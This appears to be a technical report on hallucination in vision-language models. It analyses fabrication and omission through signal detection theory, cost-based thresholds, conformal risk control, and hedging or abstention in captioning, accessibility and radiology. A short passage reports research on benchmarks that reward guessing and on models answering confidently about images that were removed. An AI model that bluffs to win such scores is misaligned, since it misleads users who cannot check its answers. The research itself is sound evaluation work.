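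Some signals inside a model may measure an object's position in the caption more than the evidence for it. Chen and colleagues tested seven signals that researchers use to detect fabrications, and manipulated both the captions and the images. In the captions, they either deleted the sentences before an object, which moved it closer to the start, or replaced them with neutral text, which left it roughly where it was. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for 93% and 98% of the resulting fall in the two signals based on attention. For two signals that compare the activations for a word with those for the image, the figures were 67% and 20%.

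Next, the researchers replaced the photo with a plain grey image but kept the original caption. The attention signals detected fabrications almost as well as before, so these signals can't have depended on what the photo showed. Signals based on word probabilities fell to chance or below. Finally, they asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious things first. Fabrications then came earlier, and the attention signals did little better than chance.

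Newer models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 4, depended less on position. Even so, a method such as BRACS, which steers when attention to the image is weak, may steer late words partly because of their position.

The grey image also divided the fabrications into two kinds. Some remained the model's most likely next word without the photo, which points to habits of language, while others depended on the photo. Signals from inside the network clearly outperformed output probabilities only on the first kind. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position alone gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.83, and adding all seven signals raised it to 0.89. None of these signals alone is the quantity that the theory calls evidence.

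### Testing for one threshold or several

Much of the theory still holds with several thresholds. For questions of one kind under one prompt, a stricter threshold trades fabrications for omissions along an ROC curve, and the area under that curve measures sensitivity. But a d' calculated from a mixture of different kinds of questions no longer measures sensitivity alone.

An experiment on text models could be adapted to check for a shared threshold. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models whether texts were written by AI and told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were. Excluding comparisons where the models gave nearly the same answer every time, the criterion shifted reliably in all 14 and d' in three. Researchers could run a version with images, telling the model what share of the objects or attributes in the questions are present and recording the margins. If objects and attributes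 share a threshold, their margins should shift by the same amount. Different shifts would mean that the model is adjusting separate thresholds.

To test for separate causes, researchers could match real and absent objects by their margins. They might choose photos where a real spoon and an absent sink both start at −0.5, then apply a steering method at several strengths. Steering that acts only on the threshold would raise both margins equally. If Si and colleagues are right, strengthening weak features would raise only the spoon's margin, and weakening false associations would lower only the sink's.

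For captions, researchers could stop the model after one sentence or after five, add "There is also a", and record the probabilities of the same present and absent objects, leaving out any the caption has already named. If all the probabilities are higher after five sentences but the ROC curve is the same, the model has become more likely to name objects whether or not they are present. If the curve is lower, the model has become worse at distinguishing present objects from absent ones. Researchers could repeat the test after inserting a false object into the caption to measure how much a single fabrication changes the probabilities and the curve.

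## Choosing an operating point from costs and base rates

The right threshold for a model depends on how much harm fabrications and omissions each cause and how often the content in question is present.

Let C_F be the cost of a fabrication and C_O the cost of an omission, each compared with giving the right answer. Suppose that, given everything the evidence shows, the content is present with probability p. If the model asserts it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. If the model denies it or leaves it out, the expected cost is p × C_O. Asserting is cheaper when

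p > C_F / (C_F + C_O)

If the two errors cost the same, the model should assert anything more likely than not. If an omission costs five times as much as a fabrication, it should assert anything with more than a one-in-six chance of being there. If a fabrication costs four times as much as an omission, it should wait until the chance exceeds 80%. (A model that can also hedge or abstain has a third option, with its own cost.)

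The probability p combines the evidence in the image with the base rate π, the share of candidates that are present. By Bayes' rule, the odds p / (1 − p) equal the prior odds π / (1 − π) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the "present" hump divided by the height of the "absent" hump at the observed strength of evidence. Substituting this into the rule gives an equivalent one. The model should assert when

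likelihood ratio > R, where R = (1 − π) / π × C_F / C_O

For humps of equal width, the likelihood ratio at criterion c is e raised to the power c × d'. Setting that equal to R and taking logarithms gives the best criterion:

c* = ln(R) / d'

Because d' is in the denominator, costs and base rates shift the best criterion most when the evidence is weak. At R = 1.8, a model with a d' of 2.2 should have a criterion of about +0.27 and finds 80% of what is present. With a d' of 0.5, the best criterion is about +1.18, and the model finds only 18%. Anything that changes sensitivity, including steering, also changes the best criterion.

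If the humps differ in width, the formula for c* no longer holds, but the likelihood-ratio rule still does. On a smooth ROC curve of the usual bowed shape, the best operating point is where the slope equals R.

### When most candidates are absent

A car-hire firm might have a model check photos of returned cars for ten kinds of damage. On average, one of the ten is present, so π is 10%. Missing real damage costs the firm five times as much as a false report, which staff can dismiss by looking at the car. R is then 9 × 1/5 = 1.8. With a d' of 2.2, c* is about +0.27, H is about 0.80 and F is about 0.09.

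If the firm had instead tuned the threshold on a benchmark like POPE, where half the objects are present, the same costs would give an R of 1/5 and a best criterion of −0.73. The table shows how several criteria would perform on 1,000 candidates, 100 of them present. In the total, each fabrication counts as 1 and each omission as 5.

| What the threshold was chosen for | c | Fabrications | Omissions | Total cost |
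|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% present, omissions five times as costly | +0.27 | 77 | 20 | 178 |
| 50% present, omissions five times as costly | −0.73 | 321 | 3 | 337 |
| 50% present, equal costs | 0 | 122 | 14 | 190 |
| 10% present, equal costs | +1.00 | 16 | 46 | 246 |

The threshold from the balanced benchmark nearly doubles the cost. It prevents 17 omissions but adds 243 fabrications, because there are nine absent candidates for every present one. Fewer than a quarter of the model's damage reports would be true. Ignoring both the costs and the base rate happens to work much better here, because the two mistakes push the threshold in opposite directions and nearly cancel. With different costs, they could push it in the same direction. More than half of the test buildings in the earthquake study were unsafe, so a threshold that suits that mix would raise too many false alarms in a district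 with little damage.

When a model's probabilities are calibrated on a balanced benchmark, half of the candidates given a probability of 50% are present. A developer can correct these probabilities for deployment, where the proportion present may differ. If only 10% of candidates are present there, the odds fall by a factor of nine and 50% becomes 10%. The firm's cut-off of one in six then corresponds to 64% on the benchmark's scale. This correction assumes that only the proportions differ. If absent objects are also harder to tell from present ones on the benchmark, as in POPE's adversarial set, the score distributions differ too and the developer needs new data.

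Detectors that check what a model has already written face a similar imbalance. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* tested three models, which fabricated between 10% and 19% of the objects they mentioned. For InstructBLIP, which had the lowest rate, a detector that flagged nothing would have been right 89.9% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the trained detector. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where to put such a detector's threshold. By the cost rule, a checker should delete an object when the chance that it is fabricated exceeds C_O / (C_F + C_O), which is 83% if an omission costs five times as much as a fabrication.

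### Costs applied to a captioning control

For captions, nobody has to estimate the base rate separately if the errors come from photos like the ones the system will describe. The published scores for reward-guided decoding, where a higher w puts more weight on avoiding fabrication, convert into errors per 100 present objects:

omissions = 100 − recall

fabrications = recall × CHAIR_i / (1 − CHAIR_i)

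Here recall is a percentage and CHAIR_i is a fraction. This calculation is ours, not Mañas and colleagues', and it is approximate because CHAIR counts mentions while recall counts distinct objects. The results are for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO photos.

| Setting | Fabrications per 100 present | Omissions per 100 present | Cheapest if a fabrication costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 3.6 | 24.0 | over 3.4 times an omission |
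| w = 0.75 | 3.8 | 23.2 | 3.0 to 3.4 times |
| w = 0.5 | 4.4 | 21.4 | 1.25 to 3.0 times |
| w = 0.25 | 6.8 | 18.4 | 0.18 to 1.25 times |
| w = 0 | 27.2 | 14.8 | under 0.18 times |
| Ordinary decoding | 14.4 | 18.7 | never cheapest |

The last column comes from comparing neighbouring settings. Going from w = 0.5 to w = 0.25 removes about 2.9 omissions and adds about 2.3 fabrications, so it is worthwhile only if a fabrication is less than 2.9 / 2.3, or about 1.25, times as bad as an omission. Ordinary decoding is never the best choice, because w = 0.25 produces fewer errors of both kinds. Setting w = 0 makes sense only for someone who would accept more than five fabrications to avoid one omission.

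The boundary between w = 1 and w = 0.75 depends on a difference of about 0.2 fabrications, which may be noise. The boundary at 0.18 is much more reliable because w = 0 produces four times as many fabrications as w = 0.25.

These boundaries are different for other photos. The same calculation on AMBER puts the switch from w = 0.75 to w = 0.5 at about 4.4 and the switch to w = 0.25 at about 1.8. Someone who considers a fabrication four times as bad as an omission should therefore choose w = 1 on COCO but w = 0.5 on AMBER. Mañas and colleagues also found different best weights for the two datasets, about 0.25 on COCO and 1 on AMBER, but they looked for the weight that reduced fabrication without losing recall. That criterion treats ordinary decoding's recall as the right amount, however bad omissions are. On AMBER it leads to w = 1, although w = 0.75 omits about four fewer objects per hundred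 and fabricates about the same number.

### What errors cost blind users

Mañas and colleagues suggest that a person with a visual impairment may want highly precise descriptions, while someone generating captions as training data may accept more errors to get more detail. Studies of blind and low-vision people suggest that their preferences are more varied.

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2016) showed six blind Twitter users captions of varying accuracy and asked whether they would rather have more information that was sometimes wrong or less information that was more reliable. The users disagreed. One wanted only what was certain, because she passed photos on to friends. She said she would probably have shared a photo of Hillary Clinton that was captioned as a man on a skateboard, and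 got into trouble for posting about politics. Another was shocked at how wrong the captions could be but still preferred more information, so that he could decide for himself what to trust.

His preference assumes that users can judge which captions to trust, but the participants often couldn't. When a caption didn't fit its tweet, they invented explanations to connect the two, even though the researchers had warned them that some captions were wrong. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) cites earlier research in which blind users caught only about half of an object detector's errors. An undetected fabrication can do more harm than one the user spots and ignores, so fabrication is worse for people who cannot check the image.

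Omissions are also a common complaint. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who use AI to identify products. On a frequency scale from 1 to 6, respondents rated accurate captions that lacked critical information at 3.8 on average, captions with extra incorrect details at 3.0, and entirely made-up captions at 2.7. The ratings measure how often people noticed each error, not how much it mattered. Some fabrications will have gone unnoticed, and more than half of the respondents said they rarely or never had a sighted person check product captions.

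The harm an error does also depends on the content. One respondent, whose husband is very allergic to peaches, had an app that identified canned pears as canned peaches. If the app reports peaches that aren't there, he misses out on some pears, but if it calls peaches pears, he may need an injection. The second error counts as both an omission of peaches and a fabrication of pears. For this household, the threshold for saying "peaches" should be far lower than the one for saying "pears".

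How easily a person can recover from an error also matters. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 20 blind and low-vision people used an app built on GPT-4o for two weeks. They asked follow-up questions in 68% of their 551 diary entries, so they could often get what the first description had left out. That makes an omission less harmful, though one participant compared getting all the information to pulling teeth, and users can't ask about something they have no reason to suspect is there.

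Fabrications in the answers were harder to correct. The app answered 22.2% of requests incorrectly, including giving wrong medication doses, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg. Users still rated its trustworthiness 3.76 out of 5 on average. In interviews for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), one participant reported double-checking anything about medicine, but participants often blamed low-stakes errors on their own camera work instead of the model. Checking makes fabrications about medicine less harmful, but only for users who do it habitually.

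None of these studies measured a cost ratio, but they indicate which way the ratio should move with the task. *AI and Accessibility* (2019) makes the same point with two uses of one vision system. The system may need a very different level of confidence to label a picture in an image search for sighted people than to label a scene for a blind pedestrian, whose safety may depend on the label.

### What errors cost in radiology

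Researchers who evaluate AI-written radiology reports have done more than most to count fabrications and omissions separately. In ReXVal, a dataset that several later evaluations use, six radiologists compared 200 candidate reports with the original reports for 50 chest X-ray studies. *RadRef* (2026) uses two of ReXVal's error categories, false findings and omitted findings. The ReXVal candidates were real reports on other patients, chosen because they scored well on automatic measures, so their mix of errors may differ from that of a report-writing model.

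Later evaluations also weigh errors by their consequences. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) gives each abnormal finding a weight of 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it would change the patient's care but is not urgent, 0.25 if it has little clinical impact, and 0 if it is expected or benign. The weight depends on the patient, so calcium in the wall of the aorta counts as benign in a 75-year-old but may require action in a 25-year-old. The weighted totals tracked radiologists' counts of significant errors slightly better than unweighted totals did, although the margins of error overlap.

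In CRIMSON's formula, a false finding subtracts its weight from the score, and a missed finding loses the same weight in credit. C_F therefore equals C_O for any one finding, and a model maximises its expected score by reporting the finding when it is more likely present than not. This threshold is the same for a collapsed lung and an extra rib. A hospital might want a lower threshold for the collapsed lung, because a false report may lead only to a second look, while missing the collapse could be fatal.

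Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, compare models with a fixed report that describes every patient as normal, so it fabricates no abnormalities but misses all real ones. In 38 of 41 tests of models that write reports on CT scans, the model made significantly more clinically important errors than the fixed report, because it added more unsupported findings than correct ones.

This ranking gives both errors equal weight. Suppose a CT model correctly reports one important finding for every two it invents. The template is better under equal weights, but the model is better if a missed finding counts three times as much as an invented one.

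For some findings, no threshold would help much. The model Merlin reported a hysterectomy in 84% of studies, including 86% of those in which the original report described a prostate. Another model, CT-CHAT, reported partial lung collapse in 57% of patients whose original report mentioned it and 49% of those whose report did not, a d' of only 0.2. The corresponding rates for NV-Reason-CT were 47% and 11%, a d' of 1.15. When d' is as low as CT-CHAT's, the best policy is usually to give every patient the same answer.

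Radiologists often disagree about which errors matter. For the same study, Corbière and colleagues had a language model write three versions of each of 100 CT reports, most with planted errors, and two radiologists reviewed every version. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the radiologists agreed at 0.69 on the total number of errors but only 0.40 on the number of significant ones. They judged 71% of the fabricated findings insignificant, although the researchers had intended every planted error to be significant. A real model's fabrications could be more or less serious than these, but the result shows that a simple count of fabrications can be a poor measure of harm.

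### A procedure for choosing the setting

A deployer can find a good setting with labelled examples from the intended use:

1. **List the content that matters.** For the car-hire firm, this is the ten kinds of damage. For each kind, ask the people who would bear the errors how many false reports they would accept to avoid one miss, and record a range instead of a single number.
2. **Label a local sample.** Use photos from the real setting, and have people check each listed item as present or absent. Estimate the base rate from a random sample.
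3. **Run every setting on the same photos.** Include the unsteered model and a version with a constant added to the logit of "yes", to check whether steering does better than a shift in threshold. Keep the prompt and the decoding method the same as in deployment, because both can move the criterion.
4. **Plot both errors, with intervals.** Draw many random samples of whole photos, with replacement, and recalculate the errors each time, since the answers about one photo are not independent. Discard any setting that another beats on both errors.
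5. **Choose the cheapest setting.** The expected cost per candidate is π × (1 − H) × C_O + (1 − π) × F × C_F. Calculate it at both ends of each cost range.
6. **Test that setting on photos that played no part in the choice.** The setting that looks best on one sample is partly the luckiest, so its error rates there will tend to be too low.
7. **Repeat after any change** in the model, the prompt, the cameras or the mix of photos.

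The local sample matters because a model's sensitivity in deployment can differ greatly from its sensitivity on the benchmark. Garg and colleagues tested four models on product photos taken by blind people. The best was 98% accurate on clear photos, but accuracy fell to 75% on photos that were blurred, rotated or badly framed. A deployer who tuned on clear photos would use the wrong d' and perhaps the wrong base rate.

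Labels taken from old records can be misleading. For *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists reviewed a set of chest X-rays and found conditions that the original reports had not mentioned. If a deployer assumes that any condition such a report doesn't mention was absent, some of the model's correct assertions will count as fabrications, and the chosen threshold will be too strict.

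The sample also has to be large enough. With 250 present and 250 absent candidates, the 95% interval is about 5 points either way for a hit rate of 80% and about 3.5 points either way for a false-alarm rate of 9%. For the car-hire firm, that means about 5 omissions and 32 fabrications either way per 1,000 candidates. Labelling more absent candidates makes sense there because they are so common. If only one candidate in ten is present, a random sample would need about 2,500 labels to include 250 present ones, so the deployer may want to find extra present examples. Adding them does not bias H or F if they are typical, but the base rate must still come from the random sample.

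### Guaranteeing a limit on one error

Sometimes a deployer has a fixed limit on one type of error instead of a cost ratio. For example, a contract may allow a system to miss no more than 10% of damage. Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing a threshold that keeps the expected error below such a limit.

The deployer first labels n photos and calculates a loss for each at every threshold. The loss here is the share of the photo's present items that the model omits, from 0 to 1. For a limit α, the method picks the highest threshold at which

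(sum of the n losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 is the loss on the next photo, assuming the model misses everything in it. With 500 labelled photos and a limit of 10%, the average loss in the sample must be at most 9.8%. With 50 photos it must be at most 8.2%, and with fewer than nine no threshold qualifies.

To see why this works, suppose the deployer also knew the next photo's loss and chose the highest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 photos was at most α. If the next photo is no different in kind from the others, its expected loss at that threshold is also at most α. The actual method uses the largest possible loss for the next photo, so its threshold is never higher, and a lower threshold can't increase omissions.

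The argument requires the labelled photos and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new camera, a change of season or a model update can break this assumption, in which case the guarantee no longer applies. The argument does not require bell curves, equal widths or a calibrated model.

The loss must also move in only one direction as the setting changes. A threshold on fixed scores meets this condition, but steering strength does not always. On AMBER, raising w from 0.75 to 1 should have made captions more cautious, but the fabricated share rose from 3.2% to 3.4%. One remedy is to replace each photo's loss at each setting with its highest loss at that setting or any more protective one. This restores the guarantee but leads to a more conservative choice of setting.

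Even when both assumptions hold, the limit applies to an average over photos and over possible calibration samples. A system that omits 10% of damage overall might miss 2% of broken windows and 40% of small scratches. A deployer who needs a limit for scratches has to calibrate on scratches alone, with enough labelled examples of them.

The method also puts no limit on the other error. With a d' of 2.2 and 10% of candidates present, limiting omissions to 10% of those present produces about 161 fabrications per 1,000 candidates. Tightening the limit to 5% prevents five more omissions but adds about 99 fabrications. Choosing 5% because it sounds safer therefore means accepting about 20 extra fabrications for each omission avoided.

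### When costs are hard to state

Few deployers can say exactly how much worse one error is than the other, and expert judgments may not provide the answer. *ReEvalMed* (2025) points out that ReXVal records how many errors radiologists considered significant but not why, so nobody can infer from it how they weighed the consequences.

Every threshold implies a ratio between the costs of fabrication and omission, even if nobody states it. Stating the ratio gives users something specific to dispute. When Facebook introduced automatic photo descriptions for blind users in 2016, it required a precision of at least 80% for each of about 100 concepts, such as "tree" or "pizza". The company wanted the descriptions to be useful without making awkward social errors, and the system could still name at least one concept in more than half of photos. If a concept's precision is exactly 80%, its least certain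 detections are right less than 80% of the time. By the cost rule, the threshold for that concept therefore implies that a fabrication is less than four times as costly as an omission.

A rough estimate of the cost ratio is often good enough. In the car-hire example, the true ratio is 5. If the firm guessed 3, its criterion would be +0.50 and its total cost would rise from 178 to 186. If it guessed 9, the criterion would be 0 and the cost would be 190. Either mistake raises the cost by less than 7%, while using the wrong base rate raises it by 89%. In the captioning sweep, w = 0.25 has the lowest cost over a sevenfold range of ratios.

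Larger disagreements do matter. If some of a hospital's radiologists think a missed finding is worse than a false one and others think the opposite, more data on the model's errors won't settle the question. The deployer can still show them how many missed and false findings per 100 patients each setting would produce, which is easier to judge than an abstract ratio.

### When users need different settings

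A single setting based on average costs can serve every user poorly. Suppose half the users of the damage checker consider an omission five times as costly as a fabrication, and the other half consider a fabrication five times as costly as an omission. Averaging their costs gives a ratio of 1 and a criterion of +1.00. Compared with the best setting for each group, this criterion raises costs by 38% for the first group and 51% for the second.

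This is a good reason to let the setting vary. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recommend that apps let blind users control the model's behaviour, including ways to match it to the type of task. Steering makes this possible because one model can serve people at different settings. Thresholds can also differ by content, as the peach allergy suggests. The cost rule applies separately to each kind of content, with its own base rate and costs.

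Adjustable settings also have drawbacks. A person who can't see the image may have trouble telling whether a change helped, since fewer fabrications and more omissions can both make the description shorter. A slider labelled only "cautious" to "detailed" would hide the difference. Describing each setting by its measured errors, such as "misses about 2 in 10 items and invents about 1 for every 15 it could have named", would help, as would starting from a default chosen for the task. Each extra setting or category also needs enough labelled examples to measure both errors, so a deployer with a small sample may do better with two or three well-tested settings than with a continuous control.

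## Hedging and abstaining as a third response

A model that can only say yes or no has to call a faint mark on a car door either damage or nothing. Many systems can also hedge ("there may be a scratch on the door") or abstain ("I can't tell from this photo"). This gives the model two thresholds instead of one. It reports damage when the evidence is above the upper threshold, denies it or doesn't mention it when the evidence is below the lower one, and hedges or abstains in between.

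### Where to put the two thresholds

Let C_A be the cost of hedging or abstaining, compared with giving the right answer, and assume that it is the same whether or not the content is present. With the same expected costs as in the rule for two responses, hedging costs less than asserting when (1 − p) × C_F is greater than C_A, and less than denying when p × C_O is greater than C_A, where p is again the probability that the content is present. The model should therefore hedge when

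C_A / C_O < p < 1 − C_A / C_F

This range exists only if C_A is less than C_F × C_O / (C_F + C_O). If the penalty for hedging is higher than that, the two thresholds merge and the model should always commit to an answer.

When both errors carry the same penalty C and abstaining carries a penalty C_A, the result is Chow's reject rule, under which the model abstains if the likelier answer has a probability below 1 − C_A / C. If the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. C. K. Chow developed the rule in a 1957 paper on character recognition and a second paper in 1970.

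In the earlier car-hire example, d' is 2.2, damage is present in 10% of candidates, and an omission costs five times as much as a false report. If a hedge makes the app ask the customer for a closer photo, at a quarter of the cost of a false report, the model should report damage when p is above 75%, report nothing when p is below 5%, and hedge in between. The table gives expected results per 1,000 candidates, 100 of which have damage.

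| Cost of a hedge | Hedge when p is between | Fabrications | Omissions | Hedges | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% and 75% | 4.2 | 7.5 | 255 | 105 |
| 0.5 | 10% and 50% | 16.1 | 13.6 | 138 | 153 |
| 0.83 or more | never | 77.2 | 20.2 | 0 | 178 |

When the penalty for hedging is small, the model fabricates and omits much less, but it is no better at telling damage from no damage. Counting only those two errors would make its sensitivity appear to have improved. To check, an evaluator can calculate d' twice, first treating every hedge as a yes and then as a no. In the first row of the table, the hit and false-alarm rates are 92.5% and 22.4% if hedges count as yes, and 34.5% and 0.5% if they count as no. Both pairs give a d' of 2.2, so they lie on the same ROC curve as before.

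### Answering fewer questions

Selective prediction is the study of models that may decline to answer. In this field, "coverage" means the share of questions a model answers, not the share of objects a caption mentions, and "risk" is the error rate among those answers. A stricter confidence threshold lowers both.

An early study of this, *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022), tested four models and showed how much keeping risk low can reduce coverage. The best model got about 70% of questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it used the probability of its top answer as its confidence, it could answer only 6.8% of questions at a risk of 1%. The researchers then trained a selector, a small network that predicts from the model's internal representations whether each answer is correct. This raised coverage to 15.6% at the same risk. A perfect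 selector would have reached 65.7%.

The selector improved the ranking of answers by how likely they were to be right, without changing any answer. This corresponds to a gain in sensitivity on yes/no questions, and the confidence threshold corresponds to the criterion. Whitehead and colleagues also set that threshold using a scoring rule that gave up to one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, the best model and its selector answered 79% of questions at a risk of 18%. With a penalty of 100, they answered 11% at a risk of 0.6%.

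A detector of wrong answers could serve as the selector, but its usual cut-off may need adjusting. The detector in *Diverging Towards Hallucination* (Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai, 2025) adds up evidence over the first ten tokens of an answer and accepts the answer if the total favours "truthful". That cut-off assumes that truthful and hallucinated answers are equally common, and it minimises expected harm only if accepting a hallucinated answer is as bad as rejecting a truthful one.

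More recent work shows that steering can almost eliminate abstention. In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied visual contrastive decoding (VCD) to nine models that were asked to identify dishes from photos. The models abstained three times in 21,816 responses. One reason is that VCD's plausibility constraint excludes low-probability words, and "unknown" is rarely probable enough to pass unless the prompt invites the model to say it.

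Inviting it in both of VCD's runs doesn't fully solve the problem. The invitation usually has a stronger effect on the run with the distorted image, where there is less to see, and VCD subtracts that run. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the invitation out of the subtraction:

new logit = logit(image, with invitation) + a × [logit(image) − logit(distorted image)]

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the published scores imply that ordinary VCD answered every question and got 43% wrong. The new version answered 81% and got 34.5% of those wrong. It gave 366 fewer wrong answers and 96 fewer right ones, which is a good trade if avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than about a quarter as much as giving a right one.

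Abstention has its own hits and false alarms, and these were less encouraging on questions from blind users. Compared with ordinary VCD, the new version raised Qwen3-VL's abstentions from 25 to 117 on 166 unanswerable questions, but also from 1 to 58 on 346 answerable ones. With unanswerable questions as the signal, d' was about 1.7 for ordinary VCD and 1.5 for the new version, though the first figure is unreliable because it depends on a single false alarm. Even so, the model mainly became more likely to abstain, and the counts give no sign that it got better at telling which questions it could answer.

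### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep guessing partly because of how developers test them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of an answer will average 0.2 points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so it should always guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. They conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

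They propose that each question state a confidence target t, such as 75%, and tell the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) This is Chow's rule written as a score. Compared with a right answer, abstaining costs 1 point and a wrong answer costs 1 / (1 − t), so the rule's threshold of 1 − C_A / C equals t.

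Stating the target matters because a hidden penalty favours whichever model happens to have a suitable threshold. With a stated target, one model can do well at every level by adjusting its answers. Evaluators can also compare its error rates at different targets to check whether it adjusts.

A test on short factual questions without images, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), illustrates the problem. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, so it almost never abstained. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on about half the questions. o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy, but if each right answer earned 1 point and each wrong answer lost 1, it would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

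The proposal fits questions with one answer better than it fits captions. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating a long response as wrong if it contains any falsehood, though they note that counting degrees of error would be natural. Applied to captions, the all-or-nothing rule would be close to CHAIR_s, which favors captions that name very little. Yes/no benchmarks such as POPE have the bias toward guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe, because "I can't tell" scores zero.

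### Questions about missing images

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports a test in which the right response is always to abstain. The company removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

According to the system card, OpenAI removed important content from users' requests during training, such as the image that a question was about, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. The test closely resembles this training, which explains part of the improvement. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of unanswerable questions, the abstention rate rose only from 44% to 53%.

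The CharXiv test also has no questions with their images intact, so a model that always claimed to see nothing would score perfectly. And a missing image is easier to notice than missing evidence within an image. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) uses pairs of simulated physics videos, in which one video shows how an event turns out and the other hides the outcome behind a wall or stops too early. It also includes questions that have no answer even when the video shows everything. Five versions of GPT-5 abstained on only 3% to 18% of the unanswerable items. When the prompt told them to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, they abstained on 34% to 66% of these items and on less than 2% of the answerable ones. Much of their earlier guessing therefore came from the prompt, not from an inability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

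### Steering models toward hedges

Steering can also change how often a model abstains. Pramono and colleagues computed a vector from the difference between Qwen3-VL-8B's activations for unanswerable and answerable videos. When the prompt allowed abstention, adding the vector raised abstention on answerable videos from 11% to 54%, and subtracting it lowered abstention on unanswerable ones from 67% to 32%. When the prompt didn't mention abstention, adding the vector raised the rate only from 0% to 1%. The results show that the vector controls abstention but not that it makes abstention more selective, because the researchers never applied it in the same direction to both kinds of video.

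The AmbiSteer method aims for selectivity. In *AMBISTEER* (November 2026), Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues studied questions such as "What is the man holding?" when the photo shows several men. A good response either asks which man the user means or answers for each of them. If there is only one man, the model should simply answer.

The method works in four steps:

1. For each of several hundred ambiguous questions, the researchers pair a response that recognises the ambiguity with one that picks a single interpretation.
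2. They subtract the model's activations for the second response from those for the first and average the differences to get a steering vector.
3. A separate classifier uses Qwen3-VL's activations to predict whether a new question is ambiguous.
4. If it predicts ambiguity, the method adds the vector in five middle-to-late layers. Otherwise it steers in the opposite direction. The prompt also asks the model to handle ambiguity.

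Riedler and colleagues tested three models with about 8 billion parameters on equal numbers of ambiguous and clear questions. When they combined the prompt with steering toward hedges on every question, the models hedged on 86.4% of the ambiguous questions but also on 66.3% of the clear ones. With AmbiSteer, the models hedged on 73.6% of the ambiguous questions and 17.0% of the clear ones. These averages correspond to a d' of about 0.7 for steering every question and 1.6 for AmbiSteer, so AmbiSteer made the models better at separating ambiguous questions from clear ones, as well as less likely to hedge. The improvement comes from the classifier, which provides information about each question that a fixed vector lacks.

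A false-alarm rate of 17% could still be a nuisance. If only one question in ten were ambiguous, 1,000 questions would produce about 74 useful hedges and 153 unnecessary ones. The classifier might also do worse on ordinary questions. It was 93.8% accurate on one of the two datasets, but a simple classifier given only the question's text reached 83.7% there, so much of the ambiguity can be detected from the wording alone. On the other dataset, where wording helped less, the main classifier was 77.2% accurate.

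A response can take the right form and still contain fabrications. Describing three men instead of one, for example, gives a model more chances to invent something. A human annotator checked each model's responses to 50 ambiguous questions that called for an answer about each possible person or object. Per model, 26 to 31 responses answered in this form and were factually consistent with the image, while another 9 to 16 used the form but contained factual errors.

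### When a hedge does not help

Chow's rule treats the cost of a hedge as fixed, but the actual cost depends on what people do next. In the car-hire example, 58 of the 255 requests for a closer photo concern real damage. If customers ignored a third of the requests at random, the firm would miss about 19 more damaged items, and its total cost would rise from 105 to about 181, slightly more than if it never hedged.

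People overlook general warnings, as the blind Twitter users in the 2016 caption study did. A hedge attached to one object is more specific, but it loses much of its value if most objects in a caption carry one. For example, "may contain peaches" is useful to someone with an allergy, but it is easy to miss in a list of eight things that a tin might contain, especially for someone listening to the list instead of reading it.

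Hedges also make caption scores harder to interpret. Suppose a kitchen photo shows eight listed objects, including a cup but no fork, and a caption says, "A refrigerator, an oven and a bowl. There may also be a cup and a fork." There are at least three ways to score it:

| Treatment of hedged objects | CHAIR_i | Object recall |
|---|---|---|
| Count them like any other mention | 20% | 50% |
| Ignore them | 0% | 38% |
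| Count them toward recall but not as fabrications | 0% | 50% |

CHAIR's word matching gives the first result, so expressing doubt about the fork doesn't improve the model's score. The third treatment rewards doubt too much. A model could list every common kitchen object after "there may also be" and get perfect scores for both fabrication and recall, while telling the user almost nothing about which objects were there. Leaving marked guesses out of the fabrication count, as the headline figure for HallE-Control does, creates part of the same problem.

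A vaguer hedge can hide an omission without naming any object. "There appear to be some other items on the counter" adds no fabrication, but a person or language model judging the caption may accept it as covering the cup. Evaluators can avoid both problems by reporting hedged objects separately, with how many are in the image and how many are not, and by counting an object as covered only when the caption names it.
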